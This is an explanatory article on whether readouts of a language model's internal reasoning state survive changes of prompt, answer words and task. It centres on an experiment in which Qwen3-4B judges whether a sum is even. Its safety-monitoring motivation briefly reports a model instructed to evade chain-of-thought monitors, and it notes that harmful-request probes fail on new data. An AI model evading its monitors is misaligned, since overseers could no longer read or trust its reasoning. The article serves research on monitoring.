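# Robustness of reasoning-state measurements in language models when prompts, answer words and tasks change

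## What is measured and what is changed

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. On all but easy problems, it often writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before its answer. To produce each token, the model computes long lists of numbers and then a probability for every possible next token. A reasoning-state readout is any procedure that turns this internal state, at some point during a task, into a number, a label or text about the model's reasoning. For example, a readout might estimate which answer the model is likely to give before it writes one, or whether that answer will be right.

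Each readout comes from a test with one prompt, one set of answer words and one kind of problem. If rewording the prompt changes the readout, the readout may reflect the prompt more than the model. Researchers test robustness by repeating the measurement with different prompts, answer words and problems to see what stays the same. The field is young, and most of its evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints on small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

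The practical interest in measuring reasoning states comes from safety monitoring. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, which is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, but the company still concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought. Some researchers also have scientific reasons for studying internal states. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that these states should be the default object of study and that the written steps give only a partial view of them, though Wang considers a result based on internal readouts alone to be suggestive.

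### Hidden states and continuation probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token of the text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token position. That vector is the hidden state. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give the update rule in a simplified form:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

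Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$. The attention term brings in information only from tokens up to and including $t$, and the MLP term is the output of a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds these two terms to the hidden state from the layer below. Since attention at the last token of a prompt covers the whole prompt, the hidden state there can carry information about all of it.

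Even a small model produces many hidden-state values. In the model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last prompt token alone has 29 hidden states of 2,048 numbers each, or about 59,000 numbers per question. Anyone who builds a readout has to choose which of these to use, and "the hidden state" is ambiguous unless the layer and token position are specified.

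After the model's last layer, a linear map turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, if a model splits "affirmative" into two tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.4 and the second a probability of 0.9 given the first, the whole word has a probability of 0.36. In practice researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent. A researcher can therefore stop a response at any token and compute how probable "yes" and "no" would be as the next words, without having the model write either.

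### Two kinds of readout

Readouts from the model's own answer probabilities are based on that computation. They need an answer verbaliser, the word or phrase that stands for an answer when someone scores the probabilities. The term goes back to *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), which turned classification into filling a blank and mapped each label to a word. Restaurant ratings from one to five, for example, became "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". For a question with two answers, the usual summary is the answer-preference score δ, the log-odds of one answer over the other. "Preference" here means only higher probability.

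A score of this kind requires no training and is exact given the model, the text so far and the answer words. But it is defined only relative to those answer words, and Schick and Schütze already used two sets for the same task, "Wrong, Right, Maybe" and "No, Yes, Maybe".

The other kind of readout uses hidden states and must be fitted to examples. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on hidden states to predict a chosen property. Researchers had trained classifiers on word vectors since 2015, and in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on every layer of image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, and wanted to find out whether a given part of the network holds any information about a given factor.

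A recent case shows the parts. For *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers took hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned in writing, copied them one at a time into runs in which the same model had to answer directly, and recorded whether the copied state recovered the answer. Their probe predicts that outcome from the state alone:

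$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}\tilde{h} + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the standardised state $\tilde{h}$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The weights $w$ have as many entries as the hidden state, so they form a vector in the same space, and the probe's output depends only on how far the state lies along $w$.

Such a vector is a direction. A common and simpler way to get one is to average the hidden states over prompts that have some property, average them over prompts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

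For LLaMA 3.1 8B, copying a state recovered the answer for only 17% of states on average, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time without having learned anything. The study therefore reports AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gets 1, while chance gets 0.5, as does the probe that always predicts failure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves it unchanged. It is a fair measure of whether a ranking stays the same after a change, but it can't show whether the cut-off between "yes" and "no" has moved.

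Two warnings about probes are older than any of this work. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that a probe's score is a function of the probe and its training data as well as of the model. He also stressed that a good score shows a correlation between the states and the property, which leaves open whether the model makes any use of that information. (A newer sort of readout, the activation verbaliser, has a second language model describe hidden states in words; despite the name it has nothing to do with answer verbalisers.)

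### Three changes to one small question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, put a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, through a task that makes the possible changes easy to see. The model receives four numbers and has to say whether a+b+c+d is even. It fills in a five-line template with the two partial sums, the total and its parity, and gives its verdict on the last line. The researchers then altered the test in three ways. With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, the versions look like this:

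| Version | What the model must decide | Form of the last line | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is a+b+c+d even? | Verdict: yes or no | yes |
| Prompt shift | Is a+b+c+d even? | Final answer = yes or no | yes |
| Verbaliser shift | Is a+b+c+d even? | Decision: affirmative or negative | affirmative |
| Task-family shift | Is (a+b) > (c+d)? | Verdict: yes or no | no |

A prompt shift changes the wording, layout or framing but not the task. Here the instructions are worded differently and the lines have new labels, but the arithmetic and the answer words "yes" and "no" stay the same. A verbaliser shift changes only the answer words. A task-family shift replaces the problem with a different kind, in this case a comparison of two sums.

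How stable a reading should be depends on what is changed. If it is supposed to reflect the model's reasoning on the sum, it should change little after a rewording. It can reasonably change more under a task-family shift, because the intermediate steps are different and, with these numbers, so is the right answer. New answer words affect the two kinds of readout differently. For a probe, they are just another change in the input, but for a score computed from answer probabilities, they change the quantity being measured. The probability of "affirmative" is a different quantity from the probability of "yes", even if the model's reasoning is identical.

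These changes can overlap in practice. The verbaliser shift of Zhang and colleagues also replaced the word "Verdict" with "Decision", which is strictly a small prompt shift.

### What can survive a change

To call a readout robust is ambiguous, because at least four different things may or may not come through a shift.

The most obvious change is in the numerical value. Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens before the readable answer the model's preference had settled. The average was 17.4 tokens in the original task and 31.1 in the comparison task, though the preference settled before the answer in both. These results are consistent with the claim that preferences settle early, but a lead of 17 tokens can't be quoted as a fact about the model.

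Whether information is present and which direction encodes it are also distinct, and easier to confuse. Zhang and colleagues trained linear regressions to recover the answer-preference score from a hidden state at layer 21. When the training data included the reworded prompt along with the other versions, predictions for new problems under that prompt correlated with the true score at about 0.95. When the reworded prompt was left out of training, the correlation fell to 0.44. The hidden states clearly still contained the information under the new wording, since a linear readout could recover it, but it did not lie along the direction that the regression had learned from the other versions. A researcher who saw only the 0.44 might wrongly conclude that the model stops representing its coming answer when the prompt changes.

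The separation also appears in work on other properties. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measures whether a request is harmful and changes the model, applying probes trained on a base model to two of its successors. The direction for harmfulness rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked requests about as well as before. However, a decision threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, so a good ranking does not guarantee that the raw values are comparable across datasets.

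Whether a measurement still works also depends on what changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) studies probes of truthfulness in medical question answering. It reports that the probe direction stayed largely intact when the register changed but failed when the corpus changed, even between two collections of exam questions. Robustness to rewording and robustness to new material therefore need separate tests.

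Papers on probes most often offer as evidence a high score on held-out items, which are examples the probe was not trained on. This guards against memorisation, though the split needs some care. The probes on copied hidden states, for instance, were tested only on states from questions they had not trained on, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. But if the held-out items come from the same setup as the training items, they share its prompt, answer words and kind of task. Any part of the reading that depends on those choices is then present in both sets and does not raise the test error. A test within one setup therefore cannot show whether the value, the finding, the information or the direction would be the same in another.

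In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a direction changes with the prompt. The study concerned a model's sense of being tested, not its reasoning, but it computed directions in the usual way, as the difference between two averages. Noël placed identical task texts inside different wrappers, meaning the framing text around a task. Two directions from the same pair of wrappers and separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs of wrappers had a cosine of about 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. With only one pair of wrappers, adding items would have made the direction look more certain without showing that it depended on the wrappers.

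Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that a probe measures what it is meant to measure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) separated three supposed types of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy, then traced all of that accuracy to differences in the format of the benchmarks. Wang, Wei and colleagues built probes to detect harmful requests, which were more than 98% accurate on held-out items. When they tested the same probes on new datasets, the accuracy of one, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

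This collapse in accuracy disqualifies the probe as a safety filter, but its cause is unclear. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is the share of requests that fall on the harmful side of the threshold. Low accuracy could mean that the direction no longer separates harmful from harmless requests in the new material, or that it still does but the threshold is in the wrong place. Measuring AUROC on new requests of both kinds would help distinguish these explanations, and retraining the probe on the new material would show whether the information was there at all.

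## Defining answer preference and the moment it settles

Measurements from different prompts are comparable only if they measure the same thing. To measure an answer preference, researchers have to decide in advance which words count as each answer, how to combine the probabilities of those words into one number, and when that number counts as settled. Zhang and colleagues give exact definitions for questions with two answers, and these can be applied without knowing which answer is correct.

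### From token probabilities to a preference score

The basic quantity is the continuation score, which is the log-probability of one specific continuation. Write $\xi$ for the model's state after the prompt and the text so far, and $y$ for a continuation of $T$ tokens. Then

$$S(y\mid\xi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid\xi,\,y_{<t})$$

To compute the terms, a researcher appends the continuation to the text and looks up the probability the model gives each token in the continuation. The two-token "affirmative" from the earlier example has a probability of 0.36, so its score is ln 0.36 = −1.02. Zhang and colleagues sum the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them, because only the sum is the log-probability of the whole phrase.

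Most answers have more than one acceptable form. If $\Sigma(a)$ is the set of verbalisers for answer $a$, the score of the answer is the logarithm of their combined probability:

$$S(a\mid\xi)=\log\sum_{y\in\Sigma(a)}e^{S(y\mid\xi)}$$

The verbalisers in a set must not overlap. If a set contained both "no" and "no, because", the probability of "no" would already include that of "no, because", so the sum would count the longer phrase twice.

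The next step rescales the answers so that their probabilities add up to one:

$$\tilde{P}(a_i\mid\xi)=\frac{e^{S(a_i\mid\xi)}}{\sum_j e^{S(a_j\mid\xi)}}$$

This is a projection onto the chosen answers, since everything else the model might write drops out. With two answers, a single number carries all the information in the projected distribution:

$$\delta(\xi)=S(\text{yes}\mid\xi)-S(\text{no}\mid\xi),\qquad \tilde{P}(\text{yes}\mid\xi)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(\xi)}}$$

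A positive δ favours yes, a negative δ favours no, and the size of δ is the margin.

Suppose that at some point in a response, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.10 and "no" 0.05. The two forms of yes add up to 0.40, which is eight times 0.05, so δ = ln 8 = 2.08. The projected probability of yes is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. If the researcher had left "Yes" off the list, the ratio would have been six and δ would have been 1.79, a small drop, but enough to fall below a threshold of 2.

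The remaining 0.55 of the probability is on other words and has no effect on δ. If all three probabilities were a hundred times smaller, δ would still be 2.08, but the model would almost certainly write something other than an answer next. This is usually the case halfway through a calculation, when neither "yes" nor "no" is a likely next word. A large δ therefore doesn't mean the model is about to answer.

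In their main experiments Zhang and colleagues scored the answers in context, for instance as a complete final line. The arithmetic of that choice is worth following. Suppose the two phrases are "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". Both scores contain the same term for the shared opening, and the subtraction removes it:

$$\delta(\xi)=\log p(\text{yes}\mid\xi,\ \text{“Verdict:”})-\log p(\text{no}\mid\xi,\ \text{“Verdict:”})$$

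So the score δ is the log-odds of yes over no, assuming the model writes "Verdict:" next, even if it is still adding the first two numbers. A different label could give a different δ, so Zhang and colleagues do not interpret δ as a belief that exists independently of wording.

### Answer onset, commitment time and lead

Researchers judge whether a preference settled early by comparing the time it settled with the answer onset, the first generated token at which a parser can identify the answer. The parser is a short piece of code that searches the response for a line of the required form, such as "Verdict: yes". Onset is reproducible, but it can come later than when a reader would know the answer. In the original parity task, for example, the line before the verdict already states whether the total is even or odd, but the parser doesn't use that line.

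The commitment time is the earliest token before onset from which δ favours the final answer and never switches sides again. The margin at that token must also reach a threshold γ. Let $a_t$ be the answer that δ favours after token $t$, and $a^{*}$ the answer that the parser finally reads:

$$\tau_{\text{commit}}=\min\{t<\tau_{\text{onset}}:\ a_t=a^{*},\ |\delta_t|\ge\gamma,\ a_s=a^{*}\ \text{for all}\ t\le s<\tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

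The lead is $\tau_{\text{onset}}-\tau_{\text{commit}}$, counted in tokens. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 2 in their main experiments, which corresponds to a projected probability of 0.88 for the favoured answer.

The following run is also invented. The parser reads "yes" at token 9, and δ takes these values before that:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
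| δ | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Favoured answer | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Tokens 1 and 2 favour yes by a large enough margin, but neither can be the commitment time because the preference flips at token 3. δ stays positive from token 5 onwards, but at token 5 it is only 0.8, which is too small. The commitment time is therefore token 6, where δ reaches 2.3, and the lead is 9 − 6 = 3 tokens.

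The result depends on the threshold γ. With γ = 0.5, the same run commits at token 5 and has a lead of 4. With γ = 3, it commits at token 7 and has a lead of 2. With γ = 5, it never commits, so it has no lead. An average lead covers only the runs that commit, so it is hard to interpret without the share of runs that do. The threshold applies only at the moment of commitment. After that, δ may fall almost to zero without changing the result, as long as its sign stays the same.

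The target is always the answer the model eventually gives, correct or not, so a model can commit early to a wrong answer. A positive lead means little by itself. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable next token, so "yes" is already the most probable next token just before the model writes it. A lead of one token is therefore automatic unless the margin is narrow or the probability is split across several spellings.

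Commitment time can also be computed only after the model has finished writing, because its definition uses the final answer and every value of δ up to onset. In the invented run, a rule that used only past tokens and stopped at the first margin of 2 would stop at token 1. It would happen to match the final answer, but it would give a lead of 8 tokens instead of 3. Nothing at token 1 distinguishes this run from one that flips at token 3 and ends in "no".

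Zhang and colleagues tested a slightly stricter rule, which also required the last three available signs to agree. On the original parity task, it stopped almost immediately, about 43 tokens before onset on average, and its answer matched the eventual answer in 52% of runs, which is close to chance. For rules that they tuned on some runs and tested on others, 90% to 100% of answers matched in a stricter version of the experiment. But each of those rules also required a minimum progress through the template, so they relied on more than δ.

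### Why restarting a greedy run is uninformative

With greedy decoding, restarting a model partway through its response and checking whether it gives the same answer can't show whether it committed to that answer early. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token given the text so far. A model restarted after token $t$ has the same text as before, so it picks the same next token, and this repeats until the end of the response. The model therefore reaches the same final answer from every restart point, whatever answer it preferred along the way.

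In the invented run, δ is −1.0 after token 4, so "no" would be about 2.7 times as probable as "yes" if the model answered there. A restart from that point would still end in "yes" because the model would first write the rest of its reasoning, which shifts the preference.

Restarts become informative when the continuations can vary. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took a single response from GPT-3.5 and went through it token by token. At each position they substituted every alternative token that had a high enough probability, sampled a batch of completions from each, and had a second language model extract the final answers. They then combined the results into one distribution over final answers per position:

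$$o_t=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

Here $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers among completions with token $w$ at position $t$, and the sum weights each token by its probability. In one greedy response to a question from the HotpotQA benchmark, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until token 34, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Restarting greedy decoding before token 34 would have reproduced the original response and its wrong answer.

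This distribution describes which answer the model is likely to give after it finishes reasoning, whereas δ compares the answers as if the reasoning stopped now. A model that has not yet done the decisive calculation may be nearly certain to get it right later, in which case $o_t$ is concentrated on one answer while δ is close to zero.

### More than two answers, and random sampling

When there are more than two possible answers, a single log-odds value can't describe the distribution. Each answer has its own score, and only the differences between scores matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers then have to choose what "settled" means. Researchers could require that the top answer stays on top, that it leads the runner-up by some margin, or that the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) falls below a limit.

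These criteria can give different results, as two invented distributions over A, B, C and D show. In the first, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is fairly low, at 0.79 (using natural logarithms), because C and D have almost no probability, yet A leads B by a log-odds of only 0.04. In the second, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. A leads every rival by a log-odds of 1.30, but the entropy is higher, at 1.18. An entropy limit of 1 would therefore count only the first distribution as settled, even though A and B are nearly tied. Researchers who report a commitment time for multiple-choice questions need to say which criterion they used. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of these criteria.

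Random sampling causes a different problem because the text so far no longer determines the final answer. A researcher can still apply the two-answer definition to each sampled run, using the answer that run produced. But if the projected probability of "yes" is 0.89 just before the answer, about one in nine of the runs that answer at that point will produce "no". In those runs δ still favours "yes" at the last token before the answer, so no commitment time exists. The alternative is to define commitment by the distribution over final answers, which Bigelow's resampling estimates, but this requires many completions for every position. Zhang and colleagues mention both options and leave them to future work.

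### Other ways to obtain a running answer

Several other methods produce an answer for each point in a response, and papers often describe their results the same way, as the moment when a model "knows" or "commits to" its answer. However, the methods measure different things, and wording affects a different part of each.

| Method | Target | Where the wording comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preference score | Relative probability of the answers if given now | Verbalisers and any label before them |
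| Forced answering | Answer the model gives when interrupted | Text that interrupts the model, accepted answer tokens |
| Trained probe | Whatever label the researcher chose, such as the final or the correct answer | Prompts and answer format of the training runs |
| Intermediate-layer decoding | Probability of a chosen token at a chosen layer | Spelling and tokenisation of that token |

Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) truncated the reasoning after each sentence and prompted for an answer, to test whether later steps still changed it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied forced answering to multiple-choice questions with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For DeepSeek-R1, they inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning,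 followed by the start of a JSON field called "answer", and converted the scores of the letters A to D into probabilities.

This is nearly the same computation as the projection above, with four answers and one verbaliser each. The inserted text plays the same role as "Verdict:" in Zhang and colleagues' score. Boppana and colleagues picked the wording that most often made the model reply immediately with one of the four letters, and they recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most probable next tokens. These choices are sensible, but a graph of "the model's answer over time" does not show them, and interrupting the model another way might give a different curve.

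Interrupting a model also puts it in a situation it would not have reached by itself. Boppana and colleagues suspect that this is why forced answering worked less well than their probes on small models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a forecasting model had to answer right after the prompt, its answer matched its most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of test questions. On the other third, either the reasoning or the forced format may have changed the answer, and the match rate alone can't show which.

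*LIFT* (2025) uses a graded variant that does not reduce the result to a single choice. It records how far an answer's log-probability drops when researchers remove a reasoning step and everything after it. Unlike δ, this number also changes if probability moves from the answer to words that are not answers.

A probe is trained to predict whatever label the researcher supplies. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict the letter that the model would eventually choose, which makes the probe comparable to δ. It uses learned weights to combine the hidden states of all tokens so far, and it can work at any stage of a response because it was trained on responses cut off at random points. Its formula contains no answer words, but its training labels are the letters A to D, so it depends on a prompt that assigned those letters to the options.

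In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict the correct value. Their problems are short chains of equations such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. The models solved nearly all the problems, so the correct value and the eventual answer were almost always the same, though they would differ on harder tasks.

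Their definition of "when" also differs from a commitment time. For a variable $v$, it is the first position at which the best layer's accuracy across the test problems exceeds 0.90:

$$t^{*}(v)=\min\{t:\ \max_{l}\ \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v)>0.90\}$$

This time describes a whole dataset, and measuring it requires every problem to have the same layout so that position $t$ means the same thing in each. For problems like the one above, probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered B with 99.7% accuracy before the written reasoning began. For A, which requires two steps, the best accuracy before the reasoning was 54.7%, and it passed 90% only during the reasoning, so by this definition the model works out A while writing. But the early states already held a good deal of information about A, since guessing evenly among ten digits would be right only 10% of the time. The model may have finished the calculation in about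 half the problems, or it may have had partial information in all of them, and a dataset-level time does not distinguish between these cases.

The remaining method, often called the logit lens, decodes the hidden states of intermediate layers by applying the linear map that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into token scores. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) does this for every layer and records only the scores of the option letters, which again restricts the measurement to a fixed list of answer tokens. This gives a sequence of scores across layers, and researchers can repeat the measurement at successive points in a response to track how the scores change.

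Such a reading is harder to interpret than one from the final layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method assumes earlier layers already use the format that the output map requires. Even when they do, later layers may replace an earlier layer's top-ranked token, so *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens does not show what the model will output.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used this method at the end of each reasoning step. They counted a model as committed when the probability of the correct answer's token exceeded 0.3. To address the format problem, they compared the results with those from tuned-lens probes, which first learn to translate each layer's states. The two methods agreed on at least 99.2% of the classifications in four tests. This agreement supports the decoding, but it doesn't test the choice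 of the correct answer's token as the target, because both methods use the same target.

The target differs from δ in two ways. First, it tracks only the correct token, so a model that strongly favors a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. Second, the 0.3 threshold applies to the token's probability over the whole vocabulary, without rescaling to the possible answers. If a state gives the correct "yes" a probability of 0.004 and "no" 0.0005, δ is 2.08, but the probability of "yes" is far below 0.3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may underestimate answers spread over several tokens.

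They report that internal commitment and the written answer agreed on 61.9% of reasoning steps, averaged over nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. To track the written answer, they checked whether the correct answer, or a variant of it, had appeared anywhere in the text so far. A response that lists all the options before choosing one can pass that check long before it makes the choice, whereas the parser of Zhang and colleagues would not register an answer until the final line.

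## One experiment under all three changes

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 352 problems: 96 in the original parity version, 96 with the reworded prompt, 96 with the new answer words and 64 in the comparison task. They used greedy decoding, so each problem produced one response. They compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save memory. They computed δ at the tokens before the verdict, which gave a curve of the model's answer preference over each response.

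Every version makes the model write out intermediate results before the verdict. The original and the reworded prompt ask for the same results under different labels:

| Line | Original | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 = a + b = ? | line1: left_part = a+b = ? |
| 2 | s2 = c + d = ? | line2: right_part = c+d = ? |
| 3 | total = s1 + s2 = ? | line3: sum_all = left_part+right_part = ? |
| 4 | parity = even or odd | line4: even_check = even or odd |
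| 5 | Verdict: yes or no | line5: Final answer = yes or no |

Under the comparison template, the model is asked to give the left sum, the right sum, the gap between them and the comparison, followed by the verdict. The parser found an answer in all 352 responses, so no responses were excluded as unreadable.

### A positive lead of no fixed length

In every version the preference settled, on average, before the answer. This was true both in the main experiment and in a stricter replication, for which Zhang and colleagues controlled the output format more tightly. Onsets and leads are in tokens, with 95% intervals in brackets:

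| Version | Correct answers (main) | Mean onset (main) | Mean lead (main) | Mean lead (replication) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 (14.9–20.2) | 3.5 (3.2–3.8) |
| Reworded prompt | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 (16.6–22.8) | 4.7 (4.0–5.7) |
| New answer words | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 (14.6–20.1) | 4.2 (3.9–4.6) |
| Comparison task | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 (28.3–33.6) | 13.7 (10.8–16.5) |

The intervals come from resampling whole responses, since successive tokens of one response are not independent observations. In the main experiment, the intervals for the three parity versions overlap heavily, so there is no clear sign that new wording or new answer words changed the lead. The new task clearly increased it. The preference settled with about 40% of the response still to come in the parity versions, compared with about 85% in the comparison task. In the comparison task, it therefore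 settled five or six tokens into the response on average, when the model can hardly have finished the first sum.

The threshold γ makes less difference. Raising it from 2 to 8 requires odds of about 3,000 to 1 instead of 7 to 1, but the mean lead fell only to 13.7 tokens in the original version, 15.3 with the reworded prompt and 16.2 with the new answer words. The lead fell more in the comparison task, but was still 20.8 tokens. The parity leads fell less because the size of the margin δ grows well beyond 8, averaging between 19 and 23 in these versions just before the verdict.

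The template makes a much larger difference. In the replication, the lead for the original parity question fell from 17.4 tokens to 3.5, although the model and the question were the same and the answer came at almost the same token (42.7 on average instead of 43.1). The most likely cause is the change in format. Zhang and colleagues ran the replication to rule out the possibility that unreadable responses had distorted the sample, but the main experiment, like the replication, had none, so a change in the sample cannot explain the shorter lead.

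Zhang and colleagues also tested additional paraphrases of the prompt, which gave mean leads of 12.6 to 16.6 tokens, and additional tasks, which gave 16.9 to 39.2. Responses without a fixed template were harder to parse, but those the parser could read also had a positive lead. So did three other models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. For Qwen2.5-3B and GLM-4-9B, the strict parser failed on the reworded prompt, and the lead appeared there only after the researchers accepted common variants of the last line, such as "line5: Final answer = yes". With only the strict parser, they might have concluded that these models do not settle early under the new wording.

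The preference consistently settles before the parser can read the answer, but how long before depends on the template and the task. Even the consistent result is weaker than it sounds, because a lead of 3.5 tokens is not much longer than the one-token lead that greedy decoding makes nearly automatic.

Work on free-form reasoning similarly finds a pattern that holds across models, while the measured value varies. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three larger open-weight models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. This sentence usually came well before the end of the reasoning, but its position depended heavily on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens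 for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. They analysed only responses in which the reasoning had improved the output, which excludes cases where the model could have answered at once.

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after the decisive sentence still affects the answer, by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after that sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to that sentence, it stayed the same in 61%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the second case they also removed all the later text, which might have helped the model recover. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the later reasoning as having little or no influence on the answer.

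### Which answer the preference follows

The score δ follows the answer the model is going to give, even when that answer is wrong. The parity versions cannot distinguish this from following the correct answer, because the model got every parity problem right. In the comparison task, 10 of the 64 answers were wrong. In 8 of these 10 runs, δ settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict. In the other 2, it never met the definition of settling.

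Under greedy decoding, δ almost has to favour the coming answer at the very end, so only its preference for that answer 18.6 tokens earlier is informative. In the wrong runs, the preference changed sides 5.5 times on average, against 0.7 in the 54 correct runs, and the final margin was 6.2 instead of 13.8. The size or steadiness of δ may therefore be related to correctness, but eight runs are far too few to establish that.

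The simple online rule stops at the first large margin if the latest signs agree. It stopped almost immediately in all four versions, so its results show how well δ at the start of a response predicts the eventual answer. The rule's answer matched the eventual one in 52% of runs in the original version, 52% with the reworded prompt and 51% with the new answer words, but in 95% of runs in the comparison task.

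For the rule to stop at once, δ must already be large at the start of nearly every run, before the model has added any of the four numbers. Plausibly, δ starts each parity run strongly biased towards one answer word, whatever the numbers are. The match rate would then be the share of runs that end in that word. The three parity rates correspond to 50, 50 and 49 runs out of 96, close to the even split expected from random numbers. However, the rates would look the same if the model began with a confident guess that varied between problems but was no better than chance. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by checking the sign of δ at the first token of every run. If it is always the same, the cause is a bias.

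A constant bias is a much less natural explanation for the comparison task. If δ had started on the same word in every run, its 95% match with the final answers would mean that 61 of the 64 answers were that word. Only 10 answers were wrong, so at least 51 of the 64 problems would have had the same correct answer. Unless the problems were that unbalanced, the preference at the first token already depended on the numbers. This would not be surprising, because the rough size of the numbers is often enough to guess which of two sums is larger, while the parity of a total depends on the last digit of every number.

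A starting bias could also lengthen the measured lead. Suppose δ starts out favouring "yes" for no good reason, the correct answer happens to be "yes", and δ never changes sides. The model then counts as committed at the first token under the definition, and the run gets a lead of about 43 tokens even though no calculation contributed to it. A minority of such runs would pull the mean above the median. The means were in fact higher, at 17 to 20 tokens, while the median was 10 with the original and the reworded prompt and 9 with the new answer words. But long leads with some other cause would have the same effect, and many runs cannot have kept their starting preference, since δ changed sides 4.3 times on average in the original version. Reporting the lead separately for runs that end in "yes" and in "no" would show whether a bias is involved, because a bias would lengthen the lead for only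 one of the two words.

### When the answer is already in the text

A more serious problem for interpreting the lead is that the fourth line of the parity template reveals the answer before the parser can read it. Only a line break, the label "Verdict" and a colon separate the word "even" or "odd" from the verdict, so the verdict comes about four tokens after the parity word, depending on how the tokeniser splits the label. A lead of four tokens or fewer may therefore be only the distance between two statements of the same answer.

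The lead in the stricter replication was 3.5 tokens. If its template kept the parity line, the model settled on average at about the moment it wrote "even" or "odd", so the measured lead is mostly the length of a label.

The typical lead of 10 tokens in the main experiment is longer than that. But the line above the parity line gives the total, and the total's last digit determines whether it is even. By a rough count, that digit comes about eight tokens before the verdict, so in a typical run the preference settled around when the model was writing the total. We would expect this if the model reads its answer off its own written work.

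The comparison task in the main experiment is the exception. With a lead of 31 tokens, the preference usually settled before the model had written either sum, so it cannot have come from the written results. This is the experiment's best evidence for a preference that precedes the written calculation. The replication is less clear, because its lead of 13.7 tokens puts the average commitment about 29 tokens into a 43-token response, by which time the model had probably written both sums.

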